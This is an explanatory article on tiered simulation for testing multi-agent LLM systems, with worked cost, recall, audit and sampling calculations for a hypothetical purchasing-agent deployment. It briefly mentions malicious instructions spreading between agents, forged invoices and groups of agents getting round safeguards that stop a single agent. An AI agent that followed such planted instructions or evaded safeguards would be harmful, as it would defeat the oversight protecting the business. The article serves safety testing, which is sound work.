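# Simulating AI agents in tiers, from cheap screening to full-model investigation

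## What is simulated, and why a full simulation costs so much

Tiered simulation tests AI agents before anyone relies on them. A tester runs a large number of scenarios with cheap substitutes for the agents, then reruns the ones that look dangerous with the real models. The substitutes are needed because a realistic run with many agents is expensive, and a single run provides very little evidence. The drawback is that testers never investigate failures that the cheap runs don't reveal.

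*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, defines an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to reach a specified goal. The guide focuses on agents that combine a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that gives it tools, a memory, and channels for messages to other agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "multi-agent system" for two or more such agents that make their own decisions and affect one another, either through messages or by changing a shared environment.

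Both papers stress that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. This is partly because an agent's next step depends on what it has read and done so far, so the same agent may behave quite differently after several rounds of exchange than it did in the first. A tester who only sends it single questions will not see this change. Testers therefore use simulation, putting the agents in a virtual environment and letting them run.

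### What a tester can replace

Suppose a wholesaler wants to hand its purchasing to forty agents. Each agent handles one class of goods by reading stock figures, writing to suppliers and placing orders, and all forty share one budget. The wholesaler wants to know beforehand in what circumstances they would overspend. A test of this system has six parts, and for each the wholesaler can use the real thing or a cheaper substitute.

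- **The agent's model.** The real thing is the model that the wholesaler will deploy, with its instructions, tools and memory. A *surrogate* is a cheaper stand-in for the agent, such as a smaller language model, a classifier fitted to the agent's earlier decisions, or a set of rules ("reorder when less than a week's stock is left").
- **The tools and environment.** The tester can connect the agents to a working copy of the ordering software, or let a language model make up the replies that the software would give. A stand-in of this kind for the agent's surroundings is an *emulator*.
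- **The users.** Staff and suppliers write to the agents. A language model that plays them is an emulator too.
- **The other agents.** All forty can run together, or one can run while a script supplies the messages of the other thirty-nine.
- **The number of agents.** Four are cheaper than forty.
- **The length of the run.** A week of orders is cheaper than a year of them.

A *full-model simulation* is a run in which every AI agent of interest is the model that would be deployed, with its tools and memory. The term applies only to the agents, so the software and suppliers around them may still be emulated.

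*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation reproduces the behaviour that matters for the question asked. The right level has to be chosen separately for each part of the simulation, and it depends on the question. If the wholesaler asks whether forty agents will together exceed the budget, the emulated suppliers can write in the wrong tone, but the simulation must get prices and the timing of each order's draw on the budget right. If the worry is that an agent will pay a forged invoice, the wording and layout of the email matter a great deal. Access controls, monitoring and other safeguards are easy to forget, but Reid and colleagues include them among the things a simulation must contain. A test that leaves out the wholesaler's spending limits is testing a different system from the one the wholesaler asked about.

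### Simulating an AI agent and simulating a person

Much of the research on simulated agents examines whether language models can stand in for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tests this with repeated cooperation games on networks, which earlier researchers had run with human players, and reports that the agents resembled people as a group but not as individual players. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) treats it as an open question whether LLM agents reproduce earlier findings about people's security and privacy habits. In all such work, the language model is a surrogate for a person, who can't be copied, reset or run a thousand times.

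When the subject of a test is an AI agent, the tester can run the full model, give it the same scenario as the surrogate, and count how often the two differ, without survey data or volunteers. This is a large advantage over simulating people, so poor results there do not carry over directly to simulating AI agents.

Test results hold only if the agent is configured as it will be in service. Reid and colleagues warn that changing the wording of a prompt or adding one tool in effect produces a different agent. They suggest deliberately rewording the prompts while keeping their intent, to see whether the behaviour of the whole group shifts.

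The surroundings are harder to simulate because there is often no original to run. The wholesaler cannot load its suppliers, its market or a competitor's agents into a test. Reid and colleagues limit their guidance to agents under the control of a single organisation, which excludes the competitor's agents but still leaves the suppliers and the market to simulate. They also point out that adding detail does not solve the problem, because a more elaborate simulation looks more like a realistic business in general but is harder to calibrate to any particular one. They suggest multiplying a failure's rate in simulation, *p*, by a safety factor, *n*, and planning for a rate of *p* × *n* in deployment, with a larger *n* where confidence in the simulation is lower. This is sensible for failures that occur too rarely in simulation, but a failure that never occurs there still has an estimated rate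 of zero, however large *n* is.

### What a run costs

If each agent calls its model once per round, the cost of a run is

agents × rounds × tokens per call × price per token.

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. They charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. OpenAI released two models on 17 November 2026, with list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Astra, the stronger one, and $2 and $10 for Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

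A large simulation, with one million agents over eight rounds, makes eight million calls. The number of tokens per call depends on the system. If each call uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, Astra costs 3.6 cents per call (1.6 cents for input and 2 cents for output), or $288,000 for the whole run.

A single run isn't enough because the agents' outputs vary by chance, so Reid and colleagues call for repeated runs from the same starting conditions to estimate how often a failure occurs. For rare failures, they think adversarial tests, in which the tester deliberately provokes trouble, are a better use of effort than many repeats under ordinary conditions. The tester also wants more than one scenario, and a hundred scenarios with ten repeats each make a thousand runs, which cost $288 million. The table also includes GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, at the 10 November rates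 listed in Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One call | One run of 8 million calls | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 3.6 cents | $288,000 | $288 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.9 cents | $72,000 | $72 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.045 cents | $3,600 | $3.6 million |

These figures are probably too low for agents that do real work, because an agent with tools may call its model several times in a round and re-reads its history each time. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens a round, the average input over eight rounds is 5,500 tokens instead of 2,000, and the Astra run costs $512,000.

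Discounts would lower the bill. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the same $8 and $40 as Astra, and at half that for batch processing, where the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. Each round of the agents' work must finish before the next can start, so the tester would have to send eight batches one after another. Providers also charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic charged $0.25 instead of $10 per million such tokens. That discount does not apply to output, which makes up $160,000 of the $288,000. Both discounts together might cut the bill to about a third, but a thousand runs would still cost tens of millions of dollars.

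Few testers need a million agents. With a thousand agents, a run costs $288 under the same assumptions, and *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) puts a run of that size at tens of dollars and tens of hours. One such run is affordable, but both time and money become a problem for a study that needs a thousand of them.

### The case for cheap models

Before language models, researchers who studied large populations mostly used agent-based models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes these as models in which each agent follows simple, explicit and reproducible rules, and complex collective behaviour emerges from the agents' interactions. They run on ordinary processors, and a researcher can vary every setting and repeat every run. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that the price of LLM calls can make the same experimental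 design unaffordable. Researchers then have to accept either simpler behaviour or fewer simulations.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues apply this to security. Their research agenda calls for testing how groups of agents get round safeguards that stop a single agent, how attacks spread between agents, and how the shape of the network affects both. They add, in a single sentence, that more tractable tools such as agent-based models "may also be necessary" for larger networks. The need is easier to accept than the method. Several of the threats in the agenda travel in free text, such as malicious instructions passed from one agent to the next, and rule-based agents don't read text. An agent-based model can represent the spread as a chance of infection per contact, but researchers must first measure that chance on the real AI models.

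Itkin proposes one intermediate option, replacing each LLM agent with a small fitted model. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents can steer opinion in online debates, also finds LLM simulations too expensive for systematic exploration. It recommends surrogates but warns that they may fail to capture tipping points and cascades. Its own simulations contain something like a tipping point. Among 200 simulated people, 5 or 20 AI agents arguing for one side made no detectable difference, and an effect appeared only at 40. A surrogate that makes people slightly too hard to persuade could put that threshold at 100, and a tester who tried 40 agents would see no effect.

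### A two-tier pipeline

A tiered pipeline is meant to combine the coverage of the cheap model with the accuracy of the expensive one. Suppose the wholesaler has drawn up 10,000 scenarios, such as late deliveries, price jumps and forged invoices. On the same assumptions as before, a run with forty agents over eight rounds costs about $11.50 with Astra, so ten repeats of every scenario would cost about $1.15 million. The wholesaler instead runs them all with Luna in the agents' place, for about $14,000, and uses the results to choose which scenarios to examine further. This cheap first tier is called the *screen*, and the scenarios it passes on are the *flagged cases*. If there are 400 of them, ten full-model runs of each cost about $46,000.

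Suppose we knew, as no real tester would, that 100 of the 10,000 scenarios would end in overspending in full simulation, and that the screen flagged 60 of them. The other 340 flagged cases are false alarms, which waste some money. The 40 failures that the screen did not flag are *misses*. *Recall*, the share of all true failures that a tier or the whole pipeline detects, is 60 percent here.

If the 40 misses were bad luck, the wholesaler could catch some of them by running the screen more often. A *blind spot* is a class of failures that the screen misses however many scenarios it runs. Reid and colleagues list five simplifications that make simulations feasible but create blind spots, and a cheap screen is likely to make several of these simplifications.

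Testing agents in isolation can hide the scale of an error. Forty copies of one model may all misread the same price list in the same way, which would be a large error for the business, but a test of one copy would show only a small one. Giving agents few tools hides any inability to choose among the many they will have in service. Toy scenarios, such as simple bargaining games, can mislead because an agent may not behave in a real negotiation as it does in a game. Short runs miss whatever develops once agents begin adapting to one another. Tidy inputs, such as a neat table instead of a long email thread with a scanned invoice, miss the errors that agents make with untidy ones.

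A *higher-order vulnerability* is a failure that appears only when several conditions, steps or agents combine. One purchasing agent might split large orders into small ones to get faster delivery, while another approves small orders without adding them up. Either habit is harmless by itself. A screen that runs one agent at a time against a script would miss this failure, even with another 10,000 scenarios of the same kind, because the two agents never interact.

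The wholesaler cannot find the misses in the screen's own results, because the screen rated those scenarios harmless. It can look for them with a *random audit*, which runs a random sample of the unflagged scenarios in full. The audit's evidence does not depend on the screen's ratings, but it does depend on the emulator. If the emulated suppliers never send the kind of forged invoice that a real fraudster would send, the failure appears in neither tier and is not counted as a miss.

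## What a two-stage pipeline finds, and how to estimate what it misses

The wholesaler's screen catches 60 of the 100 scenarios that end in overspending. Whether the screen is worth using depends on how much more a full run costs than a cheap one, and on how many harmless scenarios it flags. Suppose a cheap run costs 1 unit and a full run costs 50. That ratio is realistic, since Astra's list price is 80 times Luna's, and other fields use similar ratios. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an AI agent that designs particle-physics experiments and can choose among four tiers of simulation, with relative costs of 1, 5, 50 and 500. The agent starts with the cheapest tier unless the task needs more physical detail.

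### Cost and recall

The pipeline runs every scenario cheaply and every flagged case in full, so its cost is

cheap cost × number of scenarios + full cost × number of flagged cases.

Suppose the screen flags the 60 failures and 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless scenarios, which is another 495. That makes 555 flagged cases, somewhat more than the 400 assumed earlier, and the pipeline uses 10,000 × 1 + 555 × 50 = 37,750 units in total. The same number of units would cover 755 full runs of randomly chosen scenarios. Since one scenario in a hundred fails, about 8 of those runs would reveal failures.

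| Strategy | Full runs | Cost | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything in full | 10,000 | 500,000 | 100 |
| Screen, then rerun flagged cases | 555 | 37,750 | 60 |
| Run random scenarios in full | 755 | 37,750 | about 8 |

The pipeline finds a failure only if the screen flags it and the full run then reproduces it. So

pipeline recall = screen's recall × full tier's recall on flagged cases.

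The table assumes that one full run always reveals a failure, which makes the second factor 1, but real agents vary from run to run. If a bad scenario fails in only 30 percent of full runs, rerunning each flagged case once gives a pipeline recall of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. Rerunning each case ten times would catch 97 percent of the flagged failures (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and raise pipeline recall to 58 percent, but it would also raise the total to 287,500 units. More reruns can't raise recall above 60 percent, because the wholesaler never runs the other 40 failures on the full model.

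The second tier is good at removing false alarms. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) gives a small example in which an adversary learns to intercept a moving agent on a four-by-four grid. The grid has puddles, and the simpler of two simulators gets their effect on movement wrong. The algorithm collects failures from both simulators, checks each one in the more detailed simulator, and rejects those that could not happen there. Where it has sampled the detailed simulator often enough, it also uses those results to correct the simpler one. This can fix some of the simpler simulator's mistakes, but only in situations the search has already tried in the detailed one.

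### Verification bias

After the reruns, the wholesaler knows that 60 of its 555 flagged cases really fail, so 11 percent of the flags were right. It does not know the screen's recall, because that depends on how many of the 9,445 unflagged scenarios also fail, and it has no full-model result for any of them. The screen could have caught 60 of 100 failures or 60 of 1,000. Recall calculated from the rerun scenarios alone would be 100 percent, because the screen flagged all of them.

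Medical researchers call this error *verification bias*. Doctors usually perform the biopsy that settles a diagnosis only on patients with a suspicious scan or blood test, so they learn little about everyone else. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals. An earlier review of 145 studies found that 26 percent had it without their authors noticing.

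Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that researchers still use widely. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 people:

- The scan is abnormal for 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer.
- The scan is normal for 400 people. Of these, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 turn out to have cancer.

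Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91 percent. The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 percent.

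The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, chance decides who gets the biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) notes that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, since a doctor may have acted on something that nobody recorded. Sometimes verification is impossible. If a PET scan shows no sign that an oesophageal cancer has spread, doctors have no spot to biopsy. Testers of AI agents can avoid both problems because they can run any scenario in full, and if they choose the scenarios with a random number generator, the assumption holds by design.

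Evaluators do have to run the full model on some of the cases that screened negative. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests*, point out that the correction fails if nobody with a negative result is verified, and they repeat earlier advice to verify a random share of such people. Their own prostate cancer data came close to this. Of 403 men who took three screening tests, 221 were negative on all three, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his MRI scan. The correction applies his result to all 221 men, so it estimates that the tests missed no cancers if his biopsy was clear and 221 if it was not.

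Testers can compare two screens by verifying only the positives. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests in nonblinded randomized paired screen‐positive trials* that researchers can estimate the ratio of two tests' recalls this way, as long as both groups have the same share of sick people. The wholesaler can guarantee an equal share of failures by running both screens on the same scenarios. If one screen leads to 60 confirmed failures and the other to 45, the second has three quarters of the first one's recall. That is enough to choose between them, but the ratio would be the same however many failures both screens missed.

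### What a random audit can establish

To estimate recall, the wholesaler picks 300 of the 9,445 unflagged scenarios at random and runs them in full, which uses another 15,000 units. The 40 misses make up 0.42 percent of the unflagged scenarios, so the chance that the audit finds none of them is (1 − 40/9,445)³⁰⁰, or about 28 percent.

So a clean audit is quite likely even though the screen has missed 40 failures. To see what a clean result rules out, the wholesaler finds the miss rate at which 300 harmless results in a row would have only a 5 percent chance, which is almost exactly 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three, gives about the same answer. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed such results in a 1983 paper for doctors, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* One percent of 9,445 is about 94 scenarios. With 94 misses, the screen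 would have caught 60 of 154 failures, a recall of 39 percent.

The wholesaler can also scale up the number of misses the audit finds, as Begg and Greenes do. If the audit finds one miss in 300, that suggests about 31 among all 9,445. The table shows the most likely outcomes when the true number of misses is 40 and the true recall is 60 percent.

| Misses found in audit | Chance of this | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Upper limit on misses (95% confidence) |
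|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 | 100% | 94 |
| 1 | 36% | 31 | 66% | 148 |
| 2 | 23% | 63 | 49% | 197 |
| 3 | 10% | 94 | 39% | 242 |

One scenario more or fewer changes the estimate by 10 to 34 percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. A study of 435 participants reported that a test for the virus behind cervical cancer had a corrected recall of 100 percent. One missed case among the 122 people whom doctors examined more closely would have lowered that to 70 percent. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study 2,000 times, with 5,000 patients and 10 percent of them verified. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the test's true accuracy 77 percent of the time. This problem gets worse as screens improve, because an audit will find fewer misses.

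A larger audit helps, but the wholesaler needs about 700 full runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40 misses. Those runs use 35,000 units, nearly as much as the whole pipeline.

Lawyers face the same problem when a court orders them to hand over all relevant documents and they use software to find them. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to estimate recall by sampling both the retrieved and unretrieved documents, and why the estimate needs an interval around it. The wholesaler reruns every flagged case, so it only has to sample the unflagged ones. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the profession, because a sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points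 at 95 percent confidence. For the wholesaler, two percentage points would be 189 scenarios, almost five times the number of misses. That margin is the worst case. With a miss rate as low as 0.42 percent, the sample would be accurate to about 25 scenarios either way, but its 2,399 full runs would use 120,000 units.

Another approach is to set a target for recall and test whether the screen meets it. According to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a random sample containing 14 relevant documents is enough to certify a recall of 80 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that the search finds all 14. If recall were below 80 percent, the chance of finding all 14 would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. A larger sample allows the search to miss a few and still pass. This test is difficult for the wholesaler because it requires 14 known failures that were found without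 using the screen. If one scenario in a hundred fails, finding them takes about 1,400 full runs, or 70,000 units.

The wholesaler can get more from an audit if it has some idea where the misses are. Suppose all 40 are among 500 scenarios with scanned invoices. An audit of 300 spread evenly over the unflagged scenarios would include about 16 invoice scenarios and would still have about a 28 percent chance of finding no misses. Sixty full runs within the invoice group would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The wholesaler must then scale up the results from each group separately, and it still needs some runs elsewhere in case its suspicion is wrong.

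### Correcting a cheap average with a few full runs

Often the wholesaler wants a number more than a list of failures, for example how much the agents will overspend on average. The simplest method, *Monte Carlo*, is to draw scenarios at random, run them in full and take the average. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, describe a cheaper version, *multifidelity Monte Carlo*, that they had published two years earlier. With one cheap model and one full model, it works like this:

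1. Draw a large number of scenarios at random and run the cheap model on all of them.
2. Run the full model on a small random part of the same scenarios. These are the paired runs.
3. Take the full model's average over the paired runs.
4. Work out how far the cheap model's average over all scenarios differs from its average over the paired ones. Multiply this difference by a coefficient, α, and add it to the result of step 3.

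Suppose that in the paired runs the full model overspends by $100 on average and the cheap model by $80, while the cheap model's average over all scenarios is $86. Going by the cheap model, the paired scenarios understate average overspending by $6. With α = 1, we add that $6 to the full model's $100, which gives an estimate of $106 for the full model over all scenarios.

The cheap model can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate. Its errors enter both of the averages in step 4 and on average cancel. A poor cheap model only makes the estimate less precise. Precision depends on the correlation, ρ, between the two models' results across scenarios. The best α is ρ times the ratio of the full model's standard deviation to the cheap model's. Peherstorfer and colleagues also derive how to divide a budget. When a full run costs 50 times a cheap one, the best number of cheap runs per full run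 is

√(50 × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)),

and the variance, compared with spending the same money on full runs alone, is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ × √(1/50))².

If the two models' overspending figures have a correlation of 0.9, the wholesaler should run the screening model about 15 times for each run of the full model. Its 37,750 units then cover 584 full runs and about 8,500 screening runs. The variance falls to 32 percent of what 755 full runs would give, which is about the same as the variance from 2,400 full runs.

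If the wholesaler instead wants to know how often the agents overspend at all, each result is a yes or a no. In the example, the correlation between the screen's flags and the true failures is then only 0.24, because of the 495 false alarms and the 40 misses. The formula gives 1.01, which means the method would do slightly worse than full runs alone. The correlation has to exceed 0.28 before the screening runs are worth the compute they use. A screen can therefore be eight times better than random testing at finding failures without helping to estimate how often they occur.

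*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes the same balance between each model's cost and its correlation with the most accurate model. Testers have to estimate that correlation from pilot runs, which is difficult when failures are rare. At a 1 percent failure rate, 584 full runs would contain about six failures. The method also assumes that the paired runs are a random sample of all scenarios, so the wholesaler cannot save money by reusing its reruns of flagged cases, which have an 11 percent failure rate. It needs new full runs on randomly chosen scenarios, which also serve as an audit.

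### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* does make use of the screen's choices. The tester deliberately draws suspicious scenarios more often than they would occur and gives each of them less weight in the average. If the tester draws a scenario ten times too often, it counts for a tenth. In symbols, let *p* be a scenario's probability in ordinary operation and *q* the probability with which the tester draws it. Its weight is then *p*/*q*. In the version that Peherstorfer and colleagues review, the tester

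1. runs the cheap model on many scenarios,
2. fits a distribution *q* to those that the cheap model predicts will fail,
3. draws new scenarios from *q* and runs them in full, and
4. adds up the weights of the runs that fail and divides by the number of runs.

The result is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if *q* is above zero for every scenario that can occur. The cheap model's predictions affect only which scenarios the tester examines.

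The condition matters a great deal in the wholesaler's case. Suppose all 10,000 scenarios are equally likely, and the wholesaler makes 555 full runs with scenarios drawn at random from the flagged cases, so the unflagged scenarios have a *q* of zero. The estimate will be about 0.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, while the true rate is 1 percent. More runs would shrink the standard error further, but the estimate would stay at about 0.6 percent.

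*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same thing can happen when *q* is above zero everywhere. In its example, a quantity follows a standard bell curve centred on 0, and the system fails if the quantity is very high or very low. Suppose the limits are 3 and −3, each of which has a 0.135 percent chance of being exceeded. A tester who knows only about the high failures draws from a bell curve centred on 3. Half of the draws then fail, and the weighted average soon settles near 0.135 percent, half the true value. Draws below −3 are possible, so the formal condition holds, but they occur only about once in a billion draws, and each has a weight of more than 700,000. Until one occurs, the results look stable. The paper proves that as the limits move outwards, the estimator's true error grows exponentially, while the error that the tester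 calculates from the runs stays deceptively small.

The next test used 30,000 runs on a problem with two separate areas of likely failure. One common method, which fits a single bell curve to the failures found so far, settled on one of the two areas. Its estimate was about 50 percent too low, even though its reported relative error was under 5 percent. The method did well with two bell curves, but a tester would have to know in advance that two were needed.

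A standard protection is to use a fixed share, ε, of the full runs on scenarios drawn from the original distribution, and the rest on suspicious ones. Then *q* is at least ε × *p* for every scenario, and no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.2, the wholesaler would draw about 111 of its 555 full runs from all 10,000 scenarios and the other 444 from the flagged cases. An unflagged failure would have a weight of 5, compared with hundreds of thousands in the bell-curve example.

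The estimate is now unbiased but not yet reliable. There is a 64 percent chance that none of the 555 runs finds a miss, in which case the estimate is again about 0.6 percent, with a standard error below 0.1 percentage points. If one run finds a miss, the estimate rises to about 1.5 percent. The wholesaler should therefore choose ε as it would choose the size of an audit. By the rule of three, 111 random draws without a miss show only that the screen misses fewer than about 2.7 percent of all scenarios, so there could still be about 270 misses.

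### Where to set the threshold

Most screens give each scenario a score, and the tester decides how high a score must be to flag the scenario. Doctors make the same choice with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Cronin and Vickers mention 4 nanograms per millilitre as a typical threshold for recommending a biopsy, while Day and colleagues analysed a study that used 3.

If the score can be converted into a probability of failure, the tester should flag a scenario when that probability times the cost of a miss is greater than the cost of a full run. If a full run costs 50 units and a miss costs 5,000, the threshold is 1 percent. If a miss costs 50,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent. A false alarm costs only one full run, so when a miss is expensive, most of the scenarios a good screen flags will be false alarms.

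The next table shows a hypothetical case in which lowering the threshold increases the number of failures the wholesaler's screen catches from 60 to 80 and then to 90, with many more false alarms each time.

| Harmless scenarios flagged | Failures flagged | Total cost | Cost per additional failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 37,750 | 629 |
| 20% | 80 | 113,000 | 3,763 |
| 40% | 90 | 212,500 | 9,950 |
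| all | 100 | 510,000 | 29,750 |

Lowering the threshold makes sense as long as finding another failure costs less than missing it. If a miss costs 5,000 units, the wholesaler should stop at 20 percent. At 20,000 it should go on to 40 percent, and at 50,000 it should drop the screen and run everything in full.

To draw up such a table for a real screen, the tester needs full runs of cases below the current threshold as well as above it, because the flagged cases can't show how many more failures a lower threshold would find. An audit can supply the runs for those below it, and sampling more heavily just below the threshold is worthwhile because the decision is closest there.

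Peherstorfer and colleagues describe an engineering threshold rule that comes with a guarantee. It applies to models that predict a system's margin, meaning how far the system will stay within its limits. The tester reruns on the full model every case that the screening model places close to the limit, on either side, and accepts the screening model's result for the rest. If the screening model's margin is never wrong by more than a known amount, rerunning every case within that amount of the limit catches every failure. Mathematicians can sometimes establish such a bound for simplified physics, but nobody has one for a small language model that stands in for a large one.

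Arief and colleagues base their guarantee on a different assumption, that making a scenario more extreme never makes it safer. If the wholesaler's agents stay within budget when deliveries are five days late and prices rise by 10 percent, they should also do so when deliveries are three days late and prices rise by 5 percent. So the tester can treat a scenario as safe if it is milder in every respect than one that has already passed a full run. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to predict failures, then lower its threshold until every scenario it classifies as safe meets this condition. If the assumption holds, the classifier misses no failures, and the tester's calculated failure rate is an upper bound on the true rate.

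AI agents may well violate the assumption. A purchasing agent might respond to a small price rise by stocking up early and to a large one by asking its manager, so that only the small rise leads to overspending. Many differences between scenarios are also in the wording of messages, which has no natural order from mild to extreme.

Even without a guarantee, a lower threshold will recover failures that scored just under the old one. It does little to recover failures that the screening agents can't detect. If those agents ignore scanned attachments, a forged invoice gets the same score as a routine delivery, and the wholesaler would have to flag every routine delivery to catch the forgery.

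## Why cheap simulations miss some failures consistently

Some of the wholesaler's 40 misses come from *random error*, the chance variation between runs, and repeating the screen reduces them. Others come from *structural error*, which creates blind spots because it results from how the tester built the screen and is the same in every run.

Suppose that for 15 of the 40 misses, each cheap run has a 10 percent chance of revealing the failure. Ten more runs of each will find about ten of the 15, and fifty will find almost all of them. If the chance is zero for the other 25, no number of repeat runs can raise the screen's recall above 75 percent. Repetition also produces false alarms. A harmless scenario that looks dangerous in 1 percent of cheap runs has about a 40 percent chance of looking dangerous at least once in fifty runs.

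Rerunning known failures helps to distinguish consistent error from random error. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) does this for small models that answer questions about photographs. Wan and Wang altered each photograph in 20 ways, such as blurring, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations. Two models from the Qwen family answered 540 and 658 questions correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. The models failed 29 and 26 percent of these questions, respectively, under at least one combination. About 90 percent of the failures recurred on a rerun, while fewer than 1 percent of comparable passes turned into failures. Repeating the 40 single tests would therefore have uncovered very little. But these models always chose the most likely next word, which agents in service often don't do, so the agents' random error will be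 larger.

### Failures that need several conditions

Suppose the wholesaler lists ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as a late delivery, a price jump and a scanned invoice. Its agents overspend only when those three occur together. A screen that switches on one condition at a time runs 10 tests, and trying every pair adds 45. All 55 tests pass, but one of the 120 ways to switch on exactly three conditions fails.

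The wholesaler can do much better by switching on more conditions in each test. Of the 1,024 possible settings of ten conditions, 128 include the three that matter. If the other seven make no difference, a random setting fails one time in eight, and 23 random tests have a 95 percent chance of revealing the failure. Twelve carefully chosen tests, called a *covering array*, are enough to include every combination of any three conditions. But this won't help if the wholesaler left scanned invoices off its list, or if the screening agents can't read them.

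The size of the combinations needed depends on how many conditions real failures require. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined this by analysing 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies of other software.

| Software | Faults that need at most two conditions, or that tests of all pairs detected | Most conditions any fault needed |
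|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | over 70% | 6 |
| NASA's Remote Agent, faults in planning | over 80% | not studied |
| NASA's Remote Agent, faults in engine and interfaces | about half | not studied |

In the software Kuhn and colleagues reviewed, no fault was known to need more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, has since found the same limit in thousands of failure reports, according to its *Our Research Program*. This means far fewer tests are needed. A program with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible settings, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six inputs, but warns that this doesn't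 guarantee finding every defect.

These studies are weaker evidence about AI agents. They include only faults that somebody triggered, reported and explained, and 233 of the 342 medical recalls contained too little information to use. If each condition is present in one run out of ten, a fault that needs two conditions appears once in a hundred runs and a fault that needs six appears once in a million, so reports would contain few complex faults even if the software had many. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events, as they often do for agents that remember earlier steps. The wording of an email also has no short list of values to combine. The system in the table most like an AI agent is Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Pairwise tests of it missed about half of some kinds of fault.

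Wan and Wang tried covering arrays, in this case sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings, on their photograph questions. The arrays found 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions in the two Qwen models. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68 percent, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail found about 80 percent. So a tester who has full results for older models should use those results to choose tests for a new one.

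Their results are also relevant to the assumption behind Arief and colleagues' guarantee, that making a scenario milder never makes it more dangerous. Of the questions that passed under all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 11 to 14 percent failed under a milder one. One reason is that the milder version can have typing errors in different words.

### Thresholds in networks

Simulations of large groups can fail in another way. Suppose each purchasing agent exchanges messages with four others and starts hoarding stock when at least two of them have done so. If each neighbour is hoarding with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that the agent joins in is

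6*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

At 1 percent activity this comes to 0.06 percent. Suppose the wholesaler fits a surrogate whose response is proportional to activity, using runs in which hoarding was this rare.

| Neighbours hoarding | Agents that join in | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 35% | 1.8% |

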